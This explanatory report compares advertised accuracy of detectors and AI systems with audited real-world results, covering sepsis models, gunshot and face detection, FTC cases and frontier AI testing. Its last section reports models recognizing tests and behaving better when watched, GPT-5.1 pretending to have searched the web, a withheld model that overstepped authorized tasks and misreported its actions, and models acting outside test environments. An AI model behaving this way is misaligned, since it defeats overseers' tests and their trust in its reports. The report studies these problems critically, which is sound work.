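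Alerts can also affect the ground truth. The study identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order them. The study found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version came into use, which makes a large effect unlikely.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version of a sepsis model at nine Massachusetts hospitals without showing clinicians the scores, so the scores could not influence care. They compared the same scores, from 198,494 encounters, with three standard definitions of sepsis. A vendor could truthfully report any of the three resulting AUROCs: 0.94 under Medicare's definition, 0.89 under the one most common in research, or 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance.

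Some of the timing problem remains. With the research definition, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The improvement also helps only hospitals that install the new version. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 health care organizations using it and more than 100 still using the original.

### When performance really falls

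The Epic model's successor stayed accurate in new hospitals, but many medical models lose accuracy when they are used somewhere new. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 algorithms for reading medical images, in which 81 percent were less accurate on data from outside the place where they were developed. For nearly a quarter, the AUROC fell by at least 0.1. Hospitals use different scanners and imaging settings, and a model can learn quirks of one scanner that are unrelated to disease.

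Performance can also decline at a single site with no change to the software. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large health care organization for 18 to 24 months. After the first six months of use, their AUROCs were 0.02 to 0.07 lower than in testing before deployment. The decline was associated with missing and late data, such as laboratory results that had not arrived when the model calculated its score, and only weakly with changes in patients' age and other demographics. These are correlations in four systems, so they do not prove that missing and late data caused the decline.

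In two of Kopanitsa's systems, the predicted risks stopped matching the outcomes before the ranking of patients got much worse. If all the scores from any detector with a fixed threshold drift upward by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but more people cross the threshold and false alerts increase.

A system can get worse even if its software doesn't change, because its human reviewers can become less careful. In the loud-bangs example, careful reviewers dismissed nine in ten false alerts and raised precision from 16 to about 65 percent. If they came to trust the software and dismissed only half of the false alerts, precision would be about 27 percent. Testing the software alone would not reveal this drop, and neither would testing reviewers who knew they were being checked.

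Unlike the other causes, adaptation is deliberate, and people often adapt because the detector works. Some social media users change the letters in a slur to produce a spelling the filter hasn't learned. Even a large test on last year's posts contains few of this year's evasions. Gunshot detectors probably face less adaptation, since few people can easily change the sound of their gun.

Software updates can improve or worsen performance. Epic's second version improved on its first, and Corsight changed its algorithm after the Cambridge findings. Updates make earlier tests less relevant, including unfavorable ones, so a vendor can answer almost any audit by pointing to a newer version. The newer version may perform better, as Epic's did, but only a new test can show that.

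### Which tests buyers see

Vendors that publish only their best results will overstate accuracy on average, even if every test is sound. Suppose a detector's recall averages 80 percent across cities, and individual cities typically differ from that by about 5 points. A vendor that tests in five cities and advertises the best result will report about 86 percent on average, but the expected recall in the next city is still 80 percent. A buyer who compares several vendors and picks the one with the highest figure will also tend to overestimate its accuracy, even if no vendor has hidden any results.

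Outsiders seldom learn of unpublished tests, so it is hard to know how often vendors withhold poor results, but they can see which tests vendors cite. SoundThinking cites the Pittsburgh audit, and Corsight cites a US government ranking. Epic cites results from Colorado and a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its model to a 4 percent reduction in deaths from sepsis. These tests are real, and citing favorable evidence is normal in a dispute, but a buyer who hears only from the vendor sees only the results the vendor selected.

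Restricting access to accuracy figures can have the same effect as selecting which ones to report. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* reports that Epic said customers could see its model's formula and accuracy measurements, but the measurements were on a website for customers. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a video meeting with two Epic employees for the second version's AUROC. That figure proved accurate, but a hospital still choosing a supplier could not have looked it up in a published study.

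Buyers can protect themselves by running their own tests, and many hospitals do. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 62.6 percent of hospitals with machine learning models said they had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of them in 2023, and 70.7 percent in 2024. These figures are self-reported and do not show how good the evaluations were. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that rural hospitals and those in deprived areas evaluate their models less often than well-resourced ones.

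Hospitals can measure a detector's recall more easily than police departments can, because they usually learn within days whether a patient had sepsis, and the records are already on their computers. A police department has to run a staged trial to measure it.

### The audited cases by cause

The table sorts the main comparisons by the likeliest cause of the gap. Several have more than one cause.

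| Detector | Reported or test figure | Figure from use | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter, New York | 97% accurate | 13% of alerts confirmed | Definition of truth: how to count unresolved alerts |
| Facebook, hate speech | 97% of removals came before a user's report | 3–5% of hate speech views removed | Different quantity |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Fivefold rise in people suspected of fraud | 15% of automated findings right | Different quantity: the early figures did not measure accuracy |
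| TikTok, removed posts | 97.6% of automated removals right | 49% of the disputed removals reviewed were wrong | Different denominator: all automated removals, or only disputed ones |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | AUROC 0.76–0.83 | AUROC 0.63 | Definition and timing of sepsis |
| UK housing benefit model | 64% of high-risk reviews found a change | About 33% | Lower base rate, changed population |
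| Smart Check, Amsterdam | 20% more accurate than caseworkers | No better than caseworkers | Changed base rate, badly set threshold, possibly chance |
| Corsight, recall | 89% | 51% | Probably harder inputs or poorer equipment |
| Corsight, false alerts in Essex | 1 in 57,000 faces predicted | 4 in 2.6 million faces | None: the figure held or was better |
| Epic sepsis model, version 2 | AUROC 0.83–0.86 | AUROC 0.82–0.92 | None: the figure held |

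Duke University's Sepsis Watch also worked well at another health system. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency department encounters there and found an AUROC of 0.906 to 0.960.

The table leaves out Meta's precision figures and DWP's results for its benefit advances model, because no outsider has measured either independently.

Corsight's recall is the clearest candidate for a real fall in performance, because neither the base rate, the threshold nor unresolved alerts can explain the gap. However, the software versions may have differed.

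The housing benefit model is harder to classify. Its precision fell from 64 percent to about 33 percent, and a lower base rate could explain the whole drop. If 20 percent of claims had an undiscovered change during the pilot and about 7 percent did in later years, precision would have fallen this far even with the same recall and false positive rate.

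## What have regulators and courts found when they checked accuracy claims?

Regulators and courts have mostly found that companies had no suitable test to support their accuracy claims. They have seldom measured accuracy themselves, but they can force a company to hand over records that other auditors never see.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings cases against deceptive and unfair business practices. It can challenge an advertised figure as false, or argue that the company lacked evidence for it when making the claim. A company could therefore break the law with a figure that later turned out to be right. The FTC's cases against Workado, Evolv and Rite Aid all ended in settlements, so no court has decided whether the allegations were true.

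### Workado's text detector

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a detector of AI-written text. It advertised 98.3 percent accuracy and told customers it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, issued in August 2025, Workado neither built nor trained the model. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis, trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and released it publicly.

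The 98.3 percent accuracy figure came from the students' test on academic writing. They had also tested the model on other kinds of writing and published the results. Its best accuracy on those was 74.5 percent, and it recognized only 53.2 percent of the AI-written text. Workado sold the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday prose but never tested it on that kind of writing, or on text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4, which its advertisements named.

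The FTC's evidence is unusually easy to check because the students' results were public, but the FTC described those results confusingly. In a press release, it gave the detector's "accuracy rate" on general text as 53 percent, but that figure is the detector's recall. The advertised accuracy and the accuracy measured in the test differ by about 24 percentage points, not the 45 that the press release implies.

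The complaint also compares the detector to a coin toss, which would flag half of the AI-written text and half of the human-written text. If both of the students' figures came from one test with equal numbers of AI-written and human-written texts, the detector wrongly flagged only about 4 percent of the human-written ones. That could still cause a lot of harm in a school. If AI had written 10 percent of the essays, about two in five of the flagged essays would be the students' own work.

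Workado settled, and the final order requires it to stop advertising the accuracy of its detectors unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for the claims, according to the FTC.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. According to the FTC, the company claimed that its Express scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, work faster and more accurately than a metal detector, and cut labor costs by 70 percent. More than 800 American schools had the scanners.

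The FTC alleged that scanners in schools missed weapons while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that a scanner had reportedly failed to detect. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. The FTC's summary does not define that rate, but it probably means that half of the people who walked through set off a false alarm. If it meant that half of the alarms were false, the other half would have been for weapons, which is hard to believe in a school.

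In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to find more knives, but acknowledged that the scanners would still miss some and would raise more false alarms. Choosing a threshold usually involves this trade-off, and the schools' experience suggests that no setting both detected all weapons and ignored harmless items.

The scanners respond only to metal, according to the complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF. This helps explain why they flag laptops. Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. NBC Chicago reported that, according to the district's data, the scanners had found five knives and repeatedly flagged harmless devices such as laptops.

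Evolv settled in 2024 without admitting or denying the allegations. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), permanently bars the company from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results without reliable evidence. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Some schools could also cancel their contracts, but not those that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying them.

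Evolv's interim chief executive said the inquiry concerned "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the technology's fundamental effectiveness, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. The FTC did allege that the scanners had missed weapons, but the settlement does not establish what share they miss. The BBC also found that Evolv had falsely claimed that the UK government had tested and approved its system, according to Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims*.

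### The New York subway pilot

In the summer of 2024, New York police tried Evolv's scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, a rate of 4.29 percent. The police recovered 12 knives and no guns, according to CBS News.

The 4.29 percent false alarm rate is a share of all scans. If every knife set off an alert, only 12 of 130 alerts were correct, a precision of 9 percent. A station that scanned 10,000 riders a day would have about 430 false alarms daily at the 4.29 percent rate. The pilot averaged only about 91 scans a day across the whole system, according to ArcaMax.

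Mayor Eric Adams called the program "very impressive", while the Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who cannot afford a lawyer, told amNewYork that it was "objectively a failure". The fact that the scanners found no guns supports neither view, because few riders carry one and there may have been none to find. Even if the scanners were perfect, up to about 1 rider in 900 could have been carrying a gun, by the 3/*n* rule. The scanners could also have missed a gun without anyone knowing. To measure recall, the police could have sent officers with hidden weapons through the scanners, as British police forces do with faces on a watchlist.

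The false alarm rate is more informative, but it applies only to the setting the police used and the things these riders carried. The police statement also left out how many riders refused, how long each scan took and how many officers it required, so readers cannot work out how much staff time it took to find the 12 knives.

### Rite Aid's untested face matching

From 2012 to 2020, the drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in some stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Rite Aid did not advertise an accuracy figure for the system, and the FTC's complaint (2023) alleges that the chain never tried to obtain one. According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not test the system before using it, ask either of its two vendors for test results, or measure false alerts during a pilot. In its contract, the first vendor expressly disclaimed any responsibility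 for misidentification.

Rite Aid's watchlist included at least tens of thousands of people, while Essex Police usually searches for about 2,200 at a time. Many of the pictures on Rite Aid's list were blurry or badly lit. The length of the list and the poor quality of the pictures would probably both increase false alerts. Most entries came with instructions for employees to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally did not show the match score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one.

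Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded thousands of false matches, but they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of all alerts, so nobody can calculate the system's precision. The FTC also checked where the alerts occurred and found more than 2,000 that came so soon after a match to the same photograph in a distant city that one person could not plausibly have caused both.

A few photographs caused a large share of the problems. One produced more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. Another, added by a store in the Bronx, produced more than 1,000 alerts in about two months, nearly 5 percent of the system's total in that time. Over 99 percent of the Bronx photograph's alerts were in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded outcomes for fewer than 3 percent of these alerts, and marked every alert with a recorded outcome as a bad match.

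The FTC chose these examples for a complaint, so they show how badly a system can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does. Some false matches seriously harmed people. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another, they called the police on a Black woman whom the system had matched to a picture employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

The FTC also alleged that the system was more likely to produce false matches for women and for Black and Asian people. Its evidence is indirect, because Rite Aid had not recorded enough outcomes to compare error rates between groups. Alerts in mostly Black or Asian areas or for people with typically female names were more likely to have low match scores, and low-scoring alerts were more often wrong.

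The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*. VentureBeat reported that the company replied that it had stopped using the technology in a "small group of stores" more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation began.

### ShotSpotter's reclassified sounds

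Trials can reveal how a detector's staff reach their conclusions, because witnesses testify under oath and are cross-examined. The most detailed testimony about ShotSpotter comes from a case in Rochester, New York, where a police officer fired four shots at Silvon Simmons on April 1, 2016, and hit him three times. The officer said Simmons had fired first, while Simmons said he had no gun. Evidence of a fifth shot would therefore have supported the officer's account.

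ShotSpotter's software detected three sounds and classified them as a helicopter. Police asked the company to listen to a longer recording for more shots. In *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York wrote that the company's record shows an employee changed the classification to multiple gunshots "per customer" and raised the number from three to four. The employee also heard a fifth sound on the longer recording, about two seconds before the others.

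The software's classification was certainly wrong, since nobody disputes that the officer fired four times. The employee who changed it therefore corrected a miss. It is less certain that the fifth sound was a gunshot. Two witnesses heard only four shots, and the employee who found the fifth knew that the police were looking for more. When DWP tests its benefits model, it avoids this problem by not telling staff which requests the model flagged.

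In 2017 a jury acquitted Simmons of trying to kill the officer but convicted him of possessing a gun. The judge, Christopher Ciaccio, reversed the conviction because it relied too heavily on ShotSpotter, according to the Democrat and Chronicle's *Judge tosses conviction of man accused of shooting at cop* (2018). Ciaccio thought the science might be reliable enough alongside other evidence, but the company had raised doubts by changing its count from three shots to four and then five.

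Simmons then sued the police and ShotSpotter. The district court dismissed the claims against the company in 2023 because there was no evidence that its staff had fabricated the fifth shot. The police had not told the staff how many shots to expect. At the 2024 trial of the remaining claims, the judge let jurors hear the recordings but barred ShotSpotter's employees from giving an expert opinion on whether the sounds were gunshots. The jury found for the officers, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the result in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2025).

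The appeals court decided only that the trial judge had reasonably let the jury hear the recordings. It described the test for relevance as "a low threshold" and left questions about the system's accuracy to the jury. The jury also heard more than thirty witnesses, so its verdict does not establish that the fifth sound was a shot. In *Court to ShotSpotter Critics*, Clark, who is the company's chief executive, and Dooher called the appeal ruling "fresh judicial affirmation" that the technology meets the highest standards of accuracy.

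### Where ShotSpotter's guarantee came from

In a 2017 trial in San Francisco, ShotSpotter employee Paul Greene testified that the company's guarantee of 80 percent accuracy was "put together by our sales and marketing department, not our engineers", according to the ABA Journal's *Public defenders say modified ShotSpotter coordinates were used to implicate client*. Greene also agreed that the system had put the shooting in that case in the wrong place. A later analysis that police requested moved the location by about a block, according to a newspaper report republished by the AI Incident Database.

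ShotSpotter (2021) replied that a news article had twisted Greene's words to suggest that its accuracy rates came from marketing. It said that its 97 percent figure came from police departments' reports, and that it promised customers 90 percent. Greene's testimony is compatible with this reply, because a sales department can set a contract's guaranteed minimum without measuring anything. The testimony shows that the 80 percent guarantee was not an engineering result, but not how the company calculated the 97 percent.

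The company also called its forensic reports, which take analysts an average of eight hours to prepare for court, "100% reliable", and noted that courts had admitted its evidence in 190 cases. A judge who admits evidence decides that a jury may consider it, so the number of cases does not measure how often the reports are right. Measuring that would require comparing the reports with shootings where the number and location of the shots are known from another source.

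### How common are unsupported claims?

The FTC's three cases involve different failures. Workado had a real test result but for the wrong kind of text, Rite Aid had no test, and Evolv made absolute claims that, according to the FTC, it could not support. None of these failures depends on a detector getting worse after its release. A buyer could have discovered the first two by asking what the vendor had tested and on what data.

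These cases don't show how common such failures are among vendors, because the FTC files a complaint when it already has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law. To estimate the rate, someone would have to choose vendors at random and ask each for the evidence behind its advertised figure. The absence of a case doesn't show that a vendor's claims are sound either, since the FTC may never have examined them.

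Support for these cases continued after the FTC's leadership changed. The commissioners approved the Evolv case 5–0 in November 2024. Commissioner Holyoak supported the complaint but not the schools' right to cancel (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2024). Andrew Ferguson, who also backed the Evolv complaint, was chairman by August 2025, when the commission issued its complaint against Workado. Evolv's order bans unsupported claims indefinitely. It also requires the company to create records of its advertising and customer complaints for ten years, which would give the FTC evidence to check until the end of 2034.

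## Have tests of frontier AI before release predicted its behaviour afterwards?

Test scores have often overstated how useful or reliable a model would be, usually because the test left out something that matters in use, such as the person asking the question. The best evidence that safety tests can work comes from September 2026, when poor results led OpenAI to cancel a release. But the public never got that model, so nobody can check how it would have behaved in use.

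### Knowing the answer and helping someone

Medical advice provides one of the clearest comparisons. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a team led from the University of Oxford ran a randomized trial with 1,298 people in the UK (Bean et al., 2026). Each participant read about someone with symptoms, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any source they liked. The researchers also gave the cases directly to the models.

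| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. Some left out symptoms that the model needed, and some did not adopt its correct suggestions. The 94.9 percent figure is for the model alone, and nearly two-thirds of its correct answers were lost in conversation with users.

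Bean and colleagues also tried two cheaper tests, medical exam questions and conversations with simulated patients, but neither predicted how badly people would do. But the three models date from 2024 and the participants acted out written cases, so the gap may be smaller for current models or for people describing their own symptoms.

AI-written code can also pass a test without being acceptable to the people who maintain the software. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source projects, and a model's solution counts as correct if it passes automated tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had four maintainers from three such projects review 296 AI-written solutions for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often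 maintainers reject good human work.

A model that scored 60 percent on the benchmark would therefore have solved about 30 percent of the problems to the maintainers' satisfaction. As with the three definitions of sepsis, the result depends on what counts as a success. METR cautioned that the models got only one attempt, while a human contributor could revise the code after a reviewer's comments. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025.

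### Right once or right every time

The same set of answers can produce very different benchmark scores. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When the researchers required them to be right consistently, the average fell to 86 percent.

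The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each containing four versions of one task with changes such as different names or layout. The researchers put each question to each model six times, then used the results to calculate the chance that the model would get 16 tries in a row right, four at each version. The table compares this with *p*¹⁶, the chance of 16 successes if every try had the same independent chance of success, *p*.

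| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all right | 16 tries at a family, all right | 16 tries, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

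The models did much better than the figures in the last column because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra usually got a question right every time or wrong every time, and it almost never solved about 11 of the 544 questions. One run through the exam would reveal most of these. The smallest models were far less predictable, so a correct answer from one of them is weaker evidence about its next try. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes failed.

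The single-try rate is the relevant measure for someone who asks a question once. Consistency matters more to a company that runs the same task thousands of times a day with nobody checking the results. The 86 percent figure doesn't mean that models get 14 percent of easy questions wrong, and it would have been lower if the test had used 32 tries.

The questions were also harder for models than ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept a question only if a model in their trial panel had failed it at least once. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the researchers did not select questions based on those models' mistakes, but new models may share the weaknesses of old ones.

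People also make mistakes on these tasks. Individual volunteers correctly answered 90.8 percent of the original questions in the final exam, and the top five models each scored higher than that on a single try across the whole exam. The volunteers' figure is inflated because the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of the same four people solved. The researchers did not ask any volunteer the same question four times, so the study has no human figure for consistency.

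An average over all the questions can also be a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job. The nine best models got 83 to 97 percent of the text-only families right on all 16 tries, but 64 to 89 percent of those with images. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. A business that uses a model to read charts will probably get worse results than one that uses it to sort lists.

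### The same model in a different setup

Developers sell the same model with different settings, and users can often choose how much it reasons before answering. The scores in the table come from the highest setting that Kelly and colleagues tested. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score for 16 correct tries fell from 67.6 to 35.3 percent and Gemini 4 Carbon's fell from 80.5 to 63.1 percent, while Gemini 4 Neon's hardly changed. Carbon's loss was mostly in mathematics and rule-following, where its score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent; its score on vision tasks fell by only 3 points. A customer who chooses a cheaper setting can't rely on the advertised score or assume that performance will fall equally on all tasks.

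A dispute about setup also followed a test of election information in October 2026. A research firm working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots and search tools before the US midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, reports that 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 percent, the error could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

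Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface instead of the website (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the website. Publishing the answers from both interfaces to the same questions, collected on the same day, would settle the matter.

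The dispute affects Claude's figure much more than the overall one. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other six gave wrong answers about 11 percent of the time. Both interfaces also have real users, since many businesses build products on the developer version.

The difference matters more when a company gives its chatbot information from outside the model. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now draws on registration deadlines and voting locations that the organization Democracy Works compiles with election officials. A tester who used only the developer interface might not see the benefit. An earlier test, described in the Las Vegas Sun, had this limitation. Before the 2024 election, about 50 experts rated half of the answers from five models inaccurate, and the testers acknowledged that answers on the chatbots' websites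 might differ.

Giving a chatbot a trusted source does not guarantee correct answers. The Washington Post asked six chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every US county. Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 of these guides for *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* and found frequent errors, including a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships to supply their chatbots with election data. The errors often came from websites that appeared to be partly AI-generated. A test of the model without web search, or with web search before those websites went up, could not have found the errors that came from them.

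### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a gunshot detector, a language model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. The best model they tried, Gemini 2.5 Pro, told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on transcripts of models carrying out tasks with tools than on ordinary chats.

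That study asked models directly whether they were being tested, so it doesn't show how often they raise the possibility unprompted. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives a closer measure, reporting that the model mentioned it might be in a test in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a possible test, misbehavior became more common in some tests. This is stronger evidence than the remarks alone that recognizing a test affects behavior, because a model might recognize a test and behave no differently.

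These figures are for 2025 models, and later ones may be better at spotting tests. The effect on a safety score depends on the share of test cases the model recognizes and on how much it changes its behavior:

measured rate = (share not recognized × rate when unsuspecting) + (share recognized × rate when suspicious)

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, but misbehaves in 2 percent of other situations. Testers will measure a rate of 1.7 percent if it recognizes 13 percent of the test cases, which is close enough for most purposes, but only 0.4 percent, a fifth of the true rate, if it recognizes 80 percent. The share of test cases in which the model mentions being tested is only a lower limit on recognition, since it may recognize a test without mentioning it.

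Building tests from real use can reduce the problem. OpenAI's *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes removing identifying details from past conversations and having a model write the next reply. Researchers using this method found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This accounted for most of the deceptive behavior they found in the model's actual use. A tester writing cases by hand would have had to think of this behavior first. But old conversations can't include things that people start doing only after a new model comes out.

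Training can also make a test less informative. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026), all working with Anthropic, trained an older Claude model on cases like those in a safety test. Its score on that test improved but its results on separate audits did not, so the test score alone would have suggested that the model had become safer.

Other training in the same study did carry over. Teaching a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the two tasks were very different. A good score is therefore better evidence about behavior in use when the developer has not trained the model on cases similar to the test, but a buyer usually can't tell from the score whether the developer has done so.

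### Anthropic's report on its own acceleration

Developers also publish reports that combine test results with evidence from inside the company. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic addressed, among other questions, how much AI was speeding up its own research. Its safety policy sets a threshold for this. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI.

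*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public version of the report as saying that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

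Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. This is less than 2, so the public statement was not false on this measure, but the statement was just as compatible with 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

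METR then made its own estimate for October 2026. It judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table, with figures from Brinsa, shows how uncertain this is.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Combined benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| The same, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
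| The same, with other assumptions about how hard the tasks were | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The evidence does not firmly establish whether the rate is above or below 2, so METR did not prove that the threshold had been crossed. This uncertainty also makes the August wording look worse in one way, because a flat "not yet" left out uncertainty that the company had described in private.

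Workers' own estimates are not a reliable guide to the size of the effect. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Someone may write code in a twelfth of the time but still have to wait for a long training run, so the whole company doesn't speed up by the same factor.

Public evidence gives a different impression partly because it omits models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged, could explain the public models' results. Including the unreleased models' results makes a lasting acceleration more likely. Only Anthropic had those results, so outsiders could not have corrected the August statement.

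Readers can't check much of METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and could say where Anthropic had redacted something important, but wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It had access to internal records and staff but did not try the unreleased models itself.

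Anthropic deserves some credit for opening its records, because otherwise nobody outside the company would have known about the 1.97 figure. Other reviews drew on less evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A reviewer who reads only the company's account can catch weak reasoning but will not find evidence that the company overlooked.

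In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought it already had. On November 10 the company amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

The August report also disclosed a problem with safeguards rather than models. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had discovered an eleven-month gap in its misuse classifiers and revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. A classifier that does well in tests still offers no protection where it isn't running.

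### A release that OpenAI canceled

Tests before release sometimes change what a company does. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within its authorized tasks, and the other whether it reported its own actions truthfully.

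A comparison between two models is easier to trust than a rate measured for one model. If a test is equally artificial for both, it may give the wrong rates and still show which model is worse. The comparison could be misleading if the newer model recognised the test and so looked better than it is. Here the newer model looked worse, so that kind of error can't explain the result.

Testing also slowed OpenAI down in August of that year, when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also describes an alignment evaluation that can stop a model before the company's own staff use it.

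These decisions show that OpenAI takes some tests seriously, but they don't show how accurate the tests are. Outsiders see what happens after a model passes but rarely learn how a rejected one would have behaved, which is verification bias in reverse. They can therefore find misses, where a released model does something the tests did not predict, but they can't count false alarms.

Tests before release have sometimes failed to predict how a model would behave. Axios notes that other models had already worked autonomously outside their test environments and protections. But a list of such incidents isn't enough to calculate an error rate, because it leaves out the models that passed their tests and then behaved as predicted.

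The decision to cancel the release also depended on the company's judgment of its own test results. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. A less cautious developer with the same test results could have released the model.

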